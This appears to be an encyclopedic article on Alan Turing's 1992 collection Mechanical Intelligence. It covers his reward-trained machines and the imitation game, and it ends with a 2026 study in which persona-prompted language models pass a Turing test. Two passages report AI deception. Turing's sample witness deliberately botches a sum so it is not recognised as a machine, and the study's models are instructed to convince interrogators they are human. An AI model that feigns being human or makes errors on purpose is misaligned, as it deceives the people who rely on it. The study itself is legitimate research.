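# Turing's writings on machine intelligence and the 1992 volume "Mechanical Intelligence"

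## What the volume contains and what it leaves out

*Mechanical Intelligence* (1992) is a collection of Alan Turing's writings on computers and the possibility of intelligent machines. The computer scientist Darrel Ince edited it, and North-Holland published it in Amsterdam as one of the four volumes of the *Collected Works of A. M. Turing*. The book has 227 pages and contains seven pieces from late 1945 to 1954. It does not include Turing's 1951 talks, although descriptions of the book sometimes list them.

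Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician. In 1936 he worked out the theory behind the modern computer, and during the Second World War he broke the German navy's Enigma cipher. After the war he designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government research institute in London. In 1948 he moved to the University of Manchester, where he worked until his death.

### The universal machine and the ACE

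Most of the seven pieces assume the reader knows the imaginary machine Turing described in his 1936 paper "On Computable Numbers". It has a scanner and an endless tape of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. The scanner looks at one square at a time. It can print or erase a symbol there, move one square left or right, and change its own state, as a dial changes position. A table specifies what it does for each combination of state and symbol. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, give Turing's own example, which has four states. In state a the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into state b; in b it moves right and goes into c; in c it prints 1, moves right and goes into d; in d it moves right and returns to a. On a blank tape it prints 0 1 0 1 for ever, with an empty square after each digit.

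That machine does one job. But its table is only a row of symbols, which a tape can hold. Turing showed that a single machine with a fixed table, called the universal machine, can read such a description of any other machine and then do that machine's work. He also held that a machine of this kind can do whatever a clerk can do by following fixed rules. Logicians accept this, though nobody can strictly prove it, because "following fixed rules" is an everyday notion.

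The practical consequence is the stored program. A user gives a universal machine a new task by putting a different set of instructions, which Turing called an instruction table, into its memory. The wiring stays the same. Operators of Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of 1944, had to move plugs and switches by hand for each new task.

His design for the NPL, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE, was an electronic universal machine, except that its memory was finite and was not a tape. Turing explained why he didn't use a tape in a 1947 lecture, which the philosopher Jack Copeland reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a selection of Turing's papers with long introductions. If a problem needed three million stored entries, Turing said, the machine would have to move an average of a million entries along the tape to find the next one, which would be far too slow. The ACE would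 instead store numbers as pulses of sound in five-foot tubes of mercury. A crystal at one end of each tube would send the pulses in, another at the far end would pick them up about a millisecond later, and a circuit would clean them and feed them back. Each tube would hold 1,024 binary digits. Some 200 tubes would give the ACE about 200,000 digits, which Turing thought comparable to the memory of a minnow.

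The NPL did not build the machine as Turing planned it. A small pilot version ran its first program in May 1950, two years after he had left. A rival team at Manchester had already run the first program on any electronic stored-program computer, on 21 June 1948.

### The seven pieces in order of date

"Proposed Electronic Calculator" is the plan for the ACE, which Turing wrote to win the NPL's approval. Copeland dates it to the last three months of 1945; the laboratory's executive committee received it in February 1946 and backed it in March. Turing supplied circuit diagrams, specimen programs and a cost estimate of £11,200, whereas John von Neumann's earlier draft for the EDVAC, an American computer, contained little engineering detail. Although it is an engineering proposal, the plan is connected to Turing's interest in machine intelligence. A short passage on chess suggests that a machine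 could play very well if its users accepted an occasional serious mistake, and in a letter probably of 1946 Turing told the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that he was more interested in models of the brain's action than in practical computing. The NPL first issued the text as a report in 1972, and MIT Press published it as part of a book in 1986. Some lists give it under a longer title that begins "Proposals for the Development in the Mathematics Division".

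Turing presented the same machine to mathematicians on 20 February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society. Much of the lecture is about memory and the advantages of working with digits. He said that doubling the number of digits in a calculation takes less than twice the equipment, whereas one extra digit on an analogue machine can multiply the cost by ten. Towards the end he discussed programs that alter their own instructions and machines that learn from experience. Copeland knows of no earlier public lecture that mentions computer intelligence. The lecture stayed unpublished until the 1986 book.

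"Intelligent Machinery" reports work Turing did during a year's leave from the NPL. Its director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, let him go to Cambridge in the autumn of 1947 to study how far a machine could do the work of the higher parts of the brain. Turing finished the report in the summer of 1948, after he had resigned from the laboratory. In it he answered objections to the idea of intelligent machines and introduced the "paper machine" (a person who carries out written rules step by step, as a computer would). He devoted most of the report to unorganised machines, which start out largely random and are then shaped by training. Darwin called it a "schoolboy's essay" and thought it unfit to publish. Turing had feared a poor reception, and his friend Donald Michie remembered him fretting that it was "a bit thin for a year's time off". It was first published in 1968,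 in a collection called *Cybernetics: Key Papers*, and again in 1969 in the series *Machine Intelligence*. By then other researchers had built and trained networks of artificial neurons, and the first to do so had not known of Turing's unorganised machines.

"Checking a Large Routine" is a three-page paper that Turing gave on 24 June 1949 at the Cambridge conference inaugurating the EDSAC computer, and it appeared in the conference report. Turing asked how anyone can be sure that a long program is right. He proposed that the programmer attach assertions to chosen points in the program, each stating what the stored numbers should be when the machine reaches that point. A checker then only has to confirm, for each short stretch, that if the assertion at its start holds, so will the one at its end. Turing's example calculates n! (the product 1 × 2 × ... × n) using only addition. An outer loop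 raises a counter r towards n, and the assertion is that a store u contains r!. An inner loop adds r! to u another r times, which makes (r + 1) × r!, or (r + 1)!, so the assertion is true again when r goes up by one. When r equals n, u contains the answer.

To show that the program stops, Turing used a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. He combined both loops in one number, 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k, where s counts the rounds of the inner loop and k depends on the place in the program. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, which rewrites the proof for a modern checking tool, uses n − r for the outer loop. According to Wiedijk's *A large routine*, Turing's concepts are still the main ones in program verification, and few people know that he had them first, before Tony Hoare worked out a logic for verification in 1969.

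"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. In it, Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and must tell which is which. It is the most frequently reprinted piece in the volume and first reappeared in 1956, under the title "Can a Machine Think".

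The next piece is a chapter on games from *Faster than Thought*, a 1953 book on computers edited by B. V. Bowden. Turing wrote only the part on chess, which sets out rules exact enough for a computer to follow. The machine looks at each of its moves and each reply. Beyond that it follows only lively continuations, such as recaptures and captures of undefended pieces, until none is left. It then adds up the pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10, and divides White's total by Black's. Working backwards, it assumes that each side picks its best move. Turing preferred the ratio to the difference because it favours exchanges when one is ahead. If White leads by 10 to 8, swapping rooks leaves 5 to 3, which keeps the difference at 2 but raises the ratio from 1.25 to 1.67. If moves tie on material, the machine chooses between them using a second score for mobility,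 defended pieces and king safety.

No computer was running these rules, so Turing worked through them by hand, as a paper machine. According to ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, each move took him more than half an hour. The system beat a beginner, the wife of the economist David Champernowne, who had helped Turing devise a first version in 1948. It lost to a colleague, Alick Glennie, in the game that Turing wrote down. It opened sensibly with the king's pawn, because no other move raised the second score as much, but it soon pushed both its rook's pawns for the same reason, moves that Turing called most inappropriate. It also had no defence against forks, in which one piece attacks two at once. Turing described the system as "a caricature of my own play", but he thought a programmer could write a program that played better than the programmer did, since a fast machine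 might look a move further ahead.

"Solvable and Unsolvable Problems" (1954) is an article from the popular magazine *Science News*. Turing asked whether there is a systematic way to tell if a puzzle can be solved. There is one for the toy in which one slides fifteen numbered squares about a tray. It has 20,922,789,888,000 positions, and one could in principle list them all and see which lead to which. Other puzzles have no limit on the number of positions. In a substitution puzzle, one starts with a row of black and white counters and a list of permitted replacements. Suppose WBW may become B, and BW may become WBBW. Then WBW can become WBBBW, by way of WWBBW and WWBWBBW. But WBB can never become BW, because neither replacement reduces the number of Bs.

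Turing argued that every puzzle can take this form, and so can every systematic procedure, since a procedure is a puzzle in which there is never more than one possible move. He granted that this was "something between a theorem and a definition". He used it to prove that no general test for solvable puzzles exists. Because the rules of a puzzle are themselves a row of symbols, they can also serve as its starting position. A set of rules belongs to class I if it never allows a choice of moves and finishes at W when started on itself. All other sets of rules belong to class II. If a general test existed, it could be turned into a choice-free puzzle K that finishes at B when started on rules from class I, and at W when started on rules from class II. If K's own rules belong to class I, K must finish at B when started on them, but rules in class I finish at W when started on themselves. If K's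 rules belong to class II, K finishes at W, and because K is choice-free, that would put its rules in class I. So neither K nor the test can exist.

Turing used this to derive a version of Gödel's theorem that no systematic method of proof can settle every mathematical question. Copeland warns against reading too much into the word "unsolvable". Turing proved that no single procedure deals with all substitution puzzles, but not that there is a particular puzzle a patient mathematician could never settle.

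### Three texts that are missing

In his inventory *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges marks three texts on machine intelligence as absent from the *Collected Works* altogether. The first is "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk Turing gave in Manchester in about 1951. The second is "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. The third is "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?", a 1952 BBC discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite.

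Ince could have taken the "Heretical Theory" from a printed book, because Turing's mother, Sara Turing, had included it, with some errors, in her 1959 memoir of him. The two broadcasts existed only as typescripts until 1999, when Copeland published them with a corrected "Heretical Theory" in *Machine Intelligence 15*. Readers who want to quote Turing's remark that we should expect machines to take control will not find it in the volume, because it is in the "Heretical Theory".

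The volume also leaves out some of Turing's more technical writing on computers. Extracts from his programming handbook for the Manchester computer are in another volume of the *Collected Works*, *Mathematical Logic*. The lectures on the ACE that he and his assistant James Wilkinson gave at the Ministry of Supply are in none of the four volumes.

### The edition and its reception

Ince reproduced most of the book from pages that other publishers had already typeset. The ACE report and the 1947 lecture come from the 1986 MIT Press book. Ince left out the detailed notes on the ACE report by that book's editors, B. E. Carpenter and R. W. Doran, and wrote new notes for both texts. He used the original typescript of "Checking a Large Routine", although L. Morris and C. B. Jones had published a corrected and annotated version in 1984.

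The volume's weak point is its text of "Intelligent Machinery". Ince reprinted the 1969 version, and Hodges regrets that he reproduced its copying errors. Copeland compared that version with the NPL's own document and lists the worst errors. In one passage, Turing had explained that when he called a computer universal he did not mean that engineers could design a machine for each job, but that one machine, such as the ACE, could do every job with suitable programming. The 1969 version omits the middle of the sentence, so Turing appears to deny that suitable programming can do the job.

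The 1969 printing also gets a date wrong in Turing's table of memory sizes. Turing listed the Manchester machine "as actually working 8/7/48", meaning 8 July 1948, but the printing has 8 August 1947, more than ten months before that machine ran its first program. The 1969 editors also stated in their introduction that Turing wrote the report in September 1947. They may have been misled by a remark about the ACE in the text that carries that date, but the Manchester entry alone shows that he was still working on the report in July 1948. A reader who trusts the volume on this point will date Turing's ideas on trainable machines a year too early.

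Copeland also criticizes the games chapter, which the volume credits to Turing alone. Christopher Strachey wrote the part on draughts, and Hodges assumes that Audrey Bates wrote the part on Nim and Bowden the introduction. From the 21st move on, the recorded chess game also differs from the one in Turing's typescript.

Reviewers looked more at the ideas than at the text. Krause (1995), in *Book reviews*, praised the three volumes then available and approvingly quoted Ince's main argument for the ACE report. Turing had wanted the simplest possible hardware, with programs to do the rest. Ince argued that computer makers did the opposite for decades, and that their machines became "increasingly baroque and inefficient" until a new generation of processors with small instruction sets returned to something close to Turing's approach.

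The machines built on Turing's principles give this some support. The pilot ACE was for a time the fastest computer in the world, and the American G15, which used the same principles, was no larger than a big refrigerator and sold more than 400 units. But the simplicity made more work for programmers, who had to place each instruction so that it would emerge when needed, to avoid waiting for a number to come round in its tube. Copeland calls this work difficult and untidy. Turing also did not take simplicity to the extreme, since in the 1947 lecture he still thought that the machine should have at least an adder and a multiplier.

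The volume had few readers. Dawson (2007) thought that many people had probably never noticed the *Collected Works*, because the four books have different titles and editors and many library catalogues do not list them as a set. He also found the quality of the editing very uneven. Hodges also points to the price of over $100 a volume, which he says even libraries could not afford. Hodges lists *Mechanical Intelligence* as part 1, but Krause, in a review, calls it volume 2, so it is safer to cite it by title.

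Two later collections contain all three missing texts and are cheaper or easier to find. *The Essential Turing* adds Turing's work on logic, codebreaking and biology. Dawson judged it very well proofread, though Hodges calls its selection and comments controversial. *Alan Turing: His Work and Impact*, which S. Barry Cooper and Jan van Leeuwen edited in 2013, has 944 pages and much fuller commentary by modern specialists.

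| Text | *Mechanical Intelligence* | *The Essential Turing* | *His Work and Impact* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proposed Electronic Calculator" | yes | no | no |
| London Mathematical Society lecture | yes | yes | yes |
| "Intelligent Machinery" | yes, with errors | yes | yes |
| "Checking a Large Routine" | yes | no | yes |
| "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" | yes | yes | yes |
| Games chapter | whole chapter | Turing's part | yes |
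| "Solvable and Unsolvable Problems" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" | no | yes | yes |
| "Can Digital Computers Think?" | no | yes | yes |
| 1952 BBC discussion | no | yes | yes |

Ince's is the only one of the three books that contains the ACE report. *The Essential Turing* has the better text of "Intelligent Machinery", because Copeland worked from the NPL's document and restored symbols from Turing's draft.

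## Machines taught by reward and punishment

In his 1947 lecture, Turing said it would probably be quite easy to write instruction tables that let the ACE beat an average chess player, but he did not think such a win would mean much. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said. The stored program seemed to offer a way, because it can change its own instructions, which sit in the same memory as its numbers. After a long run, the instructions might be unrecognisable while the machine still did useful work, perhaps more efficiently than before. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work. He thought people would then have to call it intelligent.

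Turing added at once that the power to alter instructions "does not get us very far", because something else has to make the changes good ones. In the 1948 report, he looked to education for this. It would be unfair, he wrote, to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with a university graduate, who has had twenty years of contact with other people. He attributed the difference between French and English speakers to training rather than brain development. He concluded that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine, which suitable training organises. So he asked how little structure a machine could start with and still learn.

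### Networks of simple units

Turing's simplest unorganised machine, the A-type, consists of many identical units. Each has the value 0 or 1 and takes two inputs from randomly chosen units. All the units update together at regular moments. A unit's new value is 1 minus the product of its two inputs at the previous moment, so it is 0 only if both inputs were 1. Logicians call this operation NAND. Orr and Martin (2011) point out in *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* that for any rule that turns one set of 0s and 1s into another, there is an A-type that carries it out.

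Turing gave an example with five units:

| Unit | Inputs from | Start | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Moment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 5 takes one input from unit 2 and the other from itself. Both are 1 at the start, so its next value is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Every other unit has at least one input of 0, so its next value is 1. At moment 5 the machine returns to the state it had at moment 3, and from then on it alternates between two states. Every A-type eventually enters a cycle, because N units have only 2ᴺ possible states (32 here) and each state determines the next. The behaviour of these five units is simple, but Turing expected very complicated behaviour from large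 numbers of units. He thought the A-type was about the simplest model of a nervous system with random wiring.

A teacher has nothing to adjust in an A-type machine. For the B-type, Turing replaced every connection with a small circuit of three more units. Two of them take their inputs only from each other, and each always takes the opposite of the other's previous value. If one starts at 1 and the other at 0, they stay that way, and the pair stores a digit. If this digit is 1, the third unit reverses the passing signal, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the digit is 0, the third unit outputs 1 whatever arrives, which in effect cuts the connection. If the pair starts with equal values, both flip at every step, and the connection alternates between reversing and cutting. Two extra inputs on each connection would let a teacher choose how it behaves.

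Turing claimed that B-types with enough units, enough time and the right settings "will do any required job". A B-type could even become a universal machine with a limited memory. He left out the proof because it was too far from his main argument, and it is now lost.

The claim is false for B-types as Turing defined them. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, give the counterexample of exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. According to Teuscher and Sanchez, in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*, the claim fails because a unit and its two connections together amount to an OR gate. With both connections reversing, inputs x and y produce 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is 1 if either x or y is 1. With one connection cut, the result is 1 − (1 − x) × 1 = x, and with both cut it is 0. None of these results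 falls from 1 to 0 when an input rises from 0 to 1, and joining such units together does not change that. Exclusive-or, however, has to rise to 1 when the first input becomes 1 and fall back to 0 when the second does too.

Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's report, also says that a B-type cannot copy its input. Whether it can depends on where the signal enters. By the arithmetic above, a unit copies a signal that reaches it through a reversing connection if its other connection is cut. But if the signal goes straight into a unit, that unit reverses it, and no later unit can restore it. Turing's own illustration was a B-type with seven connections that passes signals on after four moments, so he evidently thought copying was possible.

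A simple repair is to make each connection either pass a signal unchanged or cut it. The units then work as they do in an A-type, and the network can compute whatever an A-type can. Copeland and Proudfoot get such a connection by putting two of Turing's circuits in a row, since two reversals cancel out. Teuscher and Sanchez need only one extra unit, a permanent inverter. Compucology's *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark* proposes leaving some connections plain, which requires no new parts. It also objects that Copeland and Proudfoot presented their double circuit as Turing's own in a 1999 article, and that they thought the alternating condition needed repeated interference. The second objection is correct, since a pair with equal values flips without interference.

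Finding the settings was a harder problem, and Turing had no procedure for training a B-type. Later researchers used evolutionary programs, which make variations on the best networks of each generation. Teuscher and Sanchez evolved a network of 100 units, with their repaired connections, to sort twenty patterns of 16 × 16 dots into Xs and Os. They evolved only the wiring for the first 200 generations, then began to adjust the switches. Training the switches generally failed if the wiring was bad, and only fairly simple tasks of this kind worked in a reasonable time. In his 1948 report, Turing mentioned "genetical or evolutionary search" as something that happens in nature, but he did not propose it as a way to train his networks.

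### Pleasure and pain

For his training experiments, Turing used the P-type, which is a machine like those of his 1936 paper rather than a network, but it has no tape and much of its table is blank. The teacher fills the blanks using two signals, pleasure and pain.

The machine is always in one of N numbered situations, and each situation has its own action. Training affects only which situation comes next. From situation s, choice 0 leads to the situation whose number is the remainder when 2s is divided by N, and choice 1 does the same with 2s + 1. A table records the choice for each situation, with U, for uncertain, where no choice is set. When the machine comes to a U, it picks 0 or 1 at random, enters the choice as tentative and follows it. It repeats that choice on later visits unless a pain signal arrives, which turns every tentative entry in the table back into U. A pleasure signal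 makes every tentative entry definite, and no later signal can change it. Turing suggested writing the tentative entries in pencil and the definite ones in ink.

Training cannot change some of the machine's choices. A memory unit or a "sense" line determines them. The teacher can send a 0 or 1 on the sense line without rewarding or punishing the machine.

Turing's small example has five situations. The machine performs action A in situation 1 and action B in situation 3. Suppose it starts in situation 3 and picks 0. Twice 3 is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so it goes to situation 1. If it picks 1 there, it returns to situation 3, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Both choices are now in the table, so it repeats BABAB without end. Turing's machine fell into this loop almost immediately, and he broke it with a pain signal, which erased the choices and let the machine pick again.

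The text of this passage in *Mechanical Intelligence* has two slips. It leaves the tentative 1 out of the list of possible entries, and it prints "0s" where Turing wrote about replacing the "Us" in the table.

In his main, much larger experiment, Turing worked on paper with a P-type that had about 1,000 situations, gave it an external memory and trained it to be a universal machine. First he applied pain continuously, so that no choice lasted, and changed the signals on some of the sense lines. From several thousand moments of visible actions, he worked out how to tell which situation the machine was in. Then, with less pain, he found which situations depended on the sense lines and memory units. This gave him the whole table apart from the blanks, and he worked out what each blank should contain. Only after this did he let the machine wander through its situations and teach it by rewarding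 right choices and punishing wrong ones. He also punished irrelevant choices, so that the machine would not get stuck in a loop of situations unrelated to the task.

The finished machine had only one kind of instruction. It took the digits p and q from two places in its memory, put 1 − pq in a third and read its next instruction from a fourth. Each unit of an A-type also computes 1 − pq.

Turing found the technique "perhaps a little disappointing", because it was not enough like the way people teach a child. He had in effect written a program himself and used pleasure and pain to enter it. A schoolteacher does not decide what should follow each state of a pupil's brain and then give rewards until the pupil matches the plan. Copeland and Proudfoot also conclude that the experiments failed as a search for teaching methods, and they note that the trainer had to supply a great deal of intelligence.

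Turing had hoped to see a machine use old skills in new ones. A machine that could already add, for example, might use its addition routine when it learnt to multiply. He could picture this in some detail, but he could not do enough by hand to observe it. He planned to simulate both the machine and a fixed "teaching policy" on an electronic computer, let them run, and then "break in as a kind of 'inspector of schools'" to see what progress there was. But once he had a computer, he turned to biological growth, and he seems never to have used the computer to simulate a neural network.

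Even full success would have given Turing only part of what he wanted, because he thought intelligence required initiative as well as discipline. A universal machine obeys any order, which he called the most extreme form of discipline. To add initiative, one could start with an ordinary computer and let it make more and more of its own decisions, or train an unorganised machine in discipline and initiative together. He thought both approaches were worth trying.

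### The child machine

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to program an adult mind directly. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to do well in the imitation game, at least against a blind player. He produced about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years and discarding nothing would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 = 1,095,000,000 digits, just enough to fill the store. Turing remarked that a faster method seemed desirable.

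Turing proposed to program a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program might be short. Educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Experimenters would not find a good child machine at the first attempt, so they would have to teach one, see how well it learnt, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it rather than waiting for a chance mutation.

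How much work is saved by teaching a child machine depends on how much must be built into it first, and Turing had no evidence on that. He said that opinions might differ, and he described another child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in.

Turing now defined reward and punishment more loosely than in 1948. Whatever happened shortly before a punishment becomes unlikely to happen again, and whatever led up to a reward becomes more likely. He noted that this assumes no feelings in the machine. He also recommended a random element, because learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and when there are many solutions, trying things at random can be better than trying them in order. He wrote that he had taught one such machine a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox" to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot identify the machine as a P-type.

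Turing argued that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of signals. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would be very sore by the end. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, which is very few compared with the number of possible poems. By the same reckoning, filling a store of 10⁹ digits would take at least 10⁹ signals, or one every second for almost 32 years.

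The teacher therefore needs other, "unemotional" channels. Rewards and punishments could teach the machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, and the teacher could then give most of the instruction through these orders. In the version with built-in logic, the machine might store the facts that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. From these it would infer the order itself, and it would be built to carry out any order inferred this way. Such a pupil would not need human senses. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education only requires some means of two-way communication.

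Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, a programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing used this difference to answer those who agreed with Ada Lovelace that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He added that a machine taught this way would probably make mistakes as people do, because what it learns is never completely certain; if it were, the machine could not unlearn it.

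### Comparison with present training

*Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) credits the 1948 report with introducing neural network training and reinforcement learning, the modern name for learning from rewards and punishments. Orr and Martin likewise class the P-type work as reinforcement learning. This is fair as a description of the general ideas, but Turing had them in separate machines. He gave no way of training the B-type, a neural network, by reward, and the P-type, which does learn from reward, isn't a neural network.

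Developers of today's language models combine the two. They first train a large network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Later they give the model tasks, and a person, another model or an automatic checker scores its answers. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This last step closely fits Turing's 1950 definition of a reward. Like the P-type, these models also need some randomness, because this training can reinforce an answer only after the model has produced it.

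Turing's machines change abruptly, whereas training today shifts a great many weights by small amounts, and later training can shift them back. Copeland and Proudfoot consider such small adjustments the key to later success, and they call the switching of a B-type connection "a savage all-or-nothing shift". Turing seems never to have considered weights. In the P-type's table, one pain signal erases every tentative choice, including the good ones, and one badly timed pleasure signal makes a mistake permanent.

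Turing also had no method for working out which of many earlier choices had led to a reward. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement algorithm, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) finds that his 1950 description broadly matches how such an algorithm chooses its actions. But a P-type stores no estimates, only a choice and whether that choice is tentative or definite. Turing didn't need estimates in 1948 because he had already worked out the right choice for every situation. Today's developers usually don't know what any particular weight should be, and they score only the model's output.

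Turing's limit on rewards still applies. Computers can now give millions of marks, which removes much of the practical difficulty, but a pass-or-fail mark on a ten-page answer conveys at most one bit of information. Language models get most of their knowledge from text before the rewards begin, which agrees with his view that rewards can be only part of teaching. But he nowhere suggested that a machine could learn by predicting text, and his unemotional channels were for giving orders to a pupil who had learnt to obey them. The comparison with children is also weaker than he supposed. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* cites several decades of research in which children's learning owes more to curiosity than to immediate rewards and punishments.

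Turing's remark about the teacher's ignorance has held up best. The people who train a large model can measure what it does and predict some of its behaviour, but they can't tell everything it has learnt by reading its billions of weights. Turing didn't experience this in his own experiment, because he had worked out his machine's whole table before he began to teach it.

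## How to judge whether a machine thinks

A teacher who can't see what goes on inside a machine has to judge it by what it does. Turing described a way to do this in 1948, turned it into the imitation game in 1950, and changed the rules again in a BBC discussion in 1952. *Mechanical Intelligence* contains the 1948 and 1950 versions but not the 1952 one.

### From chess to conversation

At the end of "Intelligent Machinery", Turing wrote that whether we find something intelligent depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain or predict its behaviour, he argued, we are little tempted to call it intelligent. He then proposed a small experiment with three people. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a paper machine that plays chess. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the machine, without knowing which. Turing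 thought C might find it quite difficult to tell, and he had already tried a rougher version himself.

The imitation game of 1950 uses typed conversation instead of chess. An interrogator first questions a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to cause a mistake, so he may describe strands nine inches long if asked about his hair. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would now be wrong as often as before.

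Typing hides the machine's body and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant, but lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and solves a simple chess problem. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621 instead of the correct answer, 105721. Turing does not point out the error, but he explains later that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

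Turing does not make it quite clear whom the machine should imitate. In her 2000 paper "Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence", Susan Sterrett distinguishes two tests. In one, a man and a machine each try to pass for a woman, and the experimenter compares their success. In the other, more familiar test, a machine tries to pass for a human being. Copeland doubts that Turing wanted machines to impersonate women. Later in Turing's paper the other witness is a man, and in a 1951 talk the question is simply whether a computer can imitate a brain. Copeland thinks the game between the man and the woman sets the score that the machine has to match.

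Turing changed the rules of his test in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a 1952 discussion with Braithwaite, Newman and Jefferson. The BBC recorded it on 10 January and broadcast it on the 14th and 23rd. In the new version, a jury questions one witness at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The jurors must not be experts on machines, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of them. Copeland thinks this version is unfair to the machine because jurors are determined not to be fooled. At the 2000 Loebner competition, an annual contest for conversation programs, judges mistook a person for a computer ten times but never mistook a computer for a person.

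### Definition, criterion or thought experiment

Hodges calls the game an operational definition of thinking, one that defines a word by a procedure for checking whether it applies. Copeland denies that it is a definition. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would think and still fail the test, so passing can't be what "thinking" means. In 1952 Turing also said that he did not want to give a definition. He suggested calling the machines that pass "Grade A", and said that whether machines could pass was not the same question as whether they think, but was "near enough for our present purpose".

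Copeland has the stronger argument, though Turing invited the confusion in 1950 when he proposed to replace one question with the other. The difference between a definition and a practical test matters because of an objection that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised in 1956. A computer that stored a suitable reply to every possible conversation of a given length would pass by looking up its answers, yet few people would say that it thinks. One imaginary case like this is enough to refute a definition, but it is a much weaker objection to a practical test, because nobody could build the table. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible strings of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

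Bernardo Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment, and *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as one. Turing did write that he was asking about "imaginable computers" rather than existing ones. But he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He seems to have wanted an argument for 1950 and an actual trial later.

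### Two forecasts

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the witnesses after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time. Copeland notes that some writers have reported this backwards, as a prediction that machines would fool the interrogator 70 per cent of the time.

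In the 1952 discussion, Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." This is compatible with his other forecast, since fooling an average interrogator for five minutes in three games out of ten is much easier than withstanding any question.

### Language models in the game

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first version released in 2025) reports the fullest trial so far, which used Turing's arrangement of one interrogator and two witnesses. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for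 up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

Two of the language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, played both with and without a "persona" prompt, which told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this prompt, the model still had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, and information about the game and recent news. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

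| Machine | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa with persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa without persona | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | 17 | 25 |

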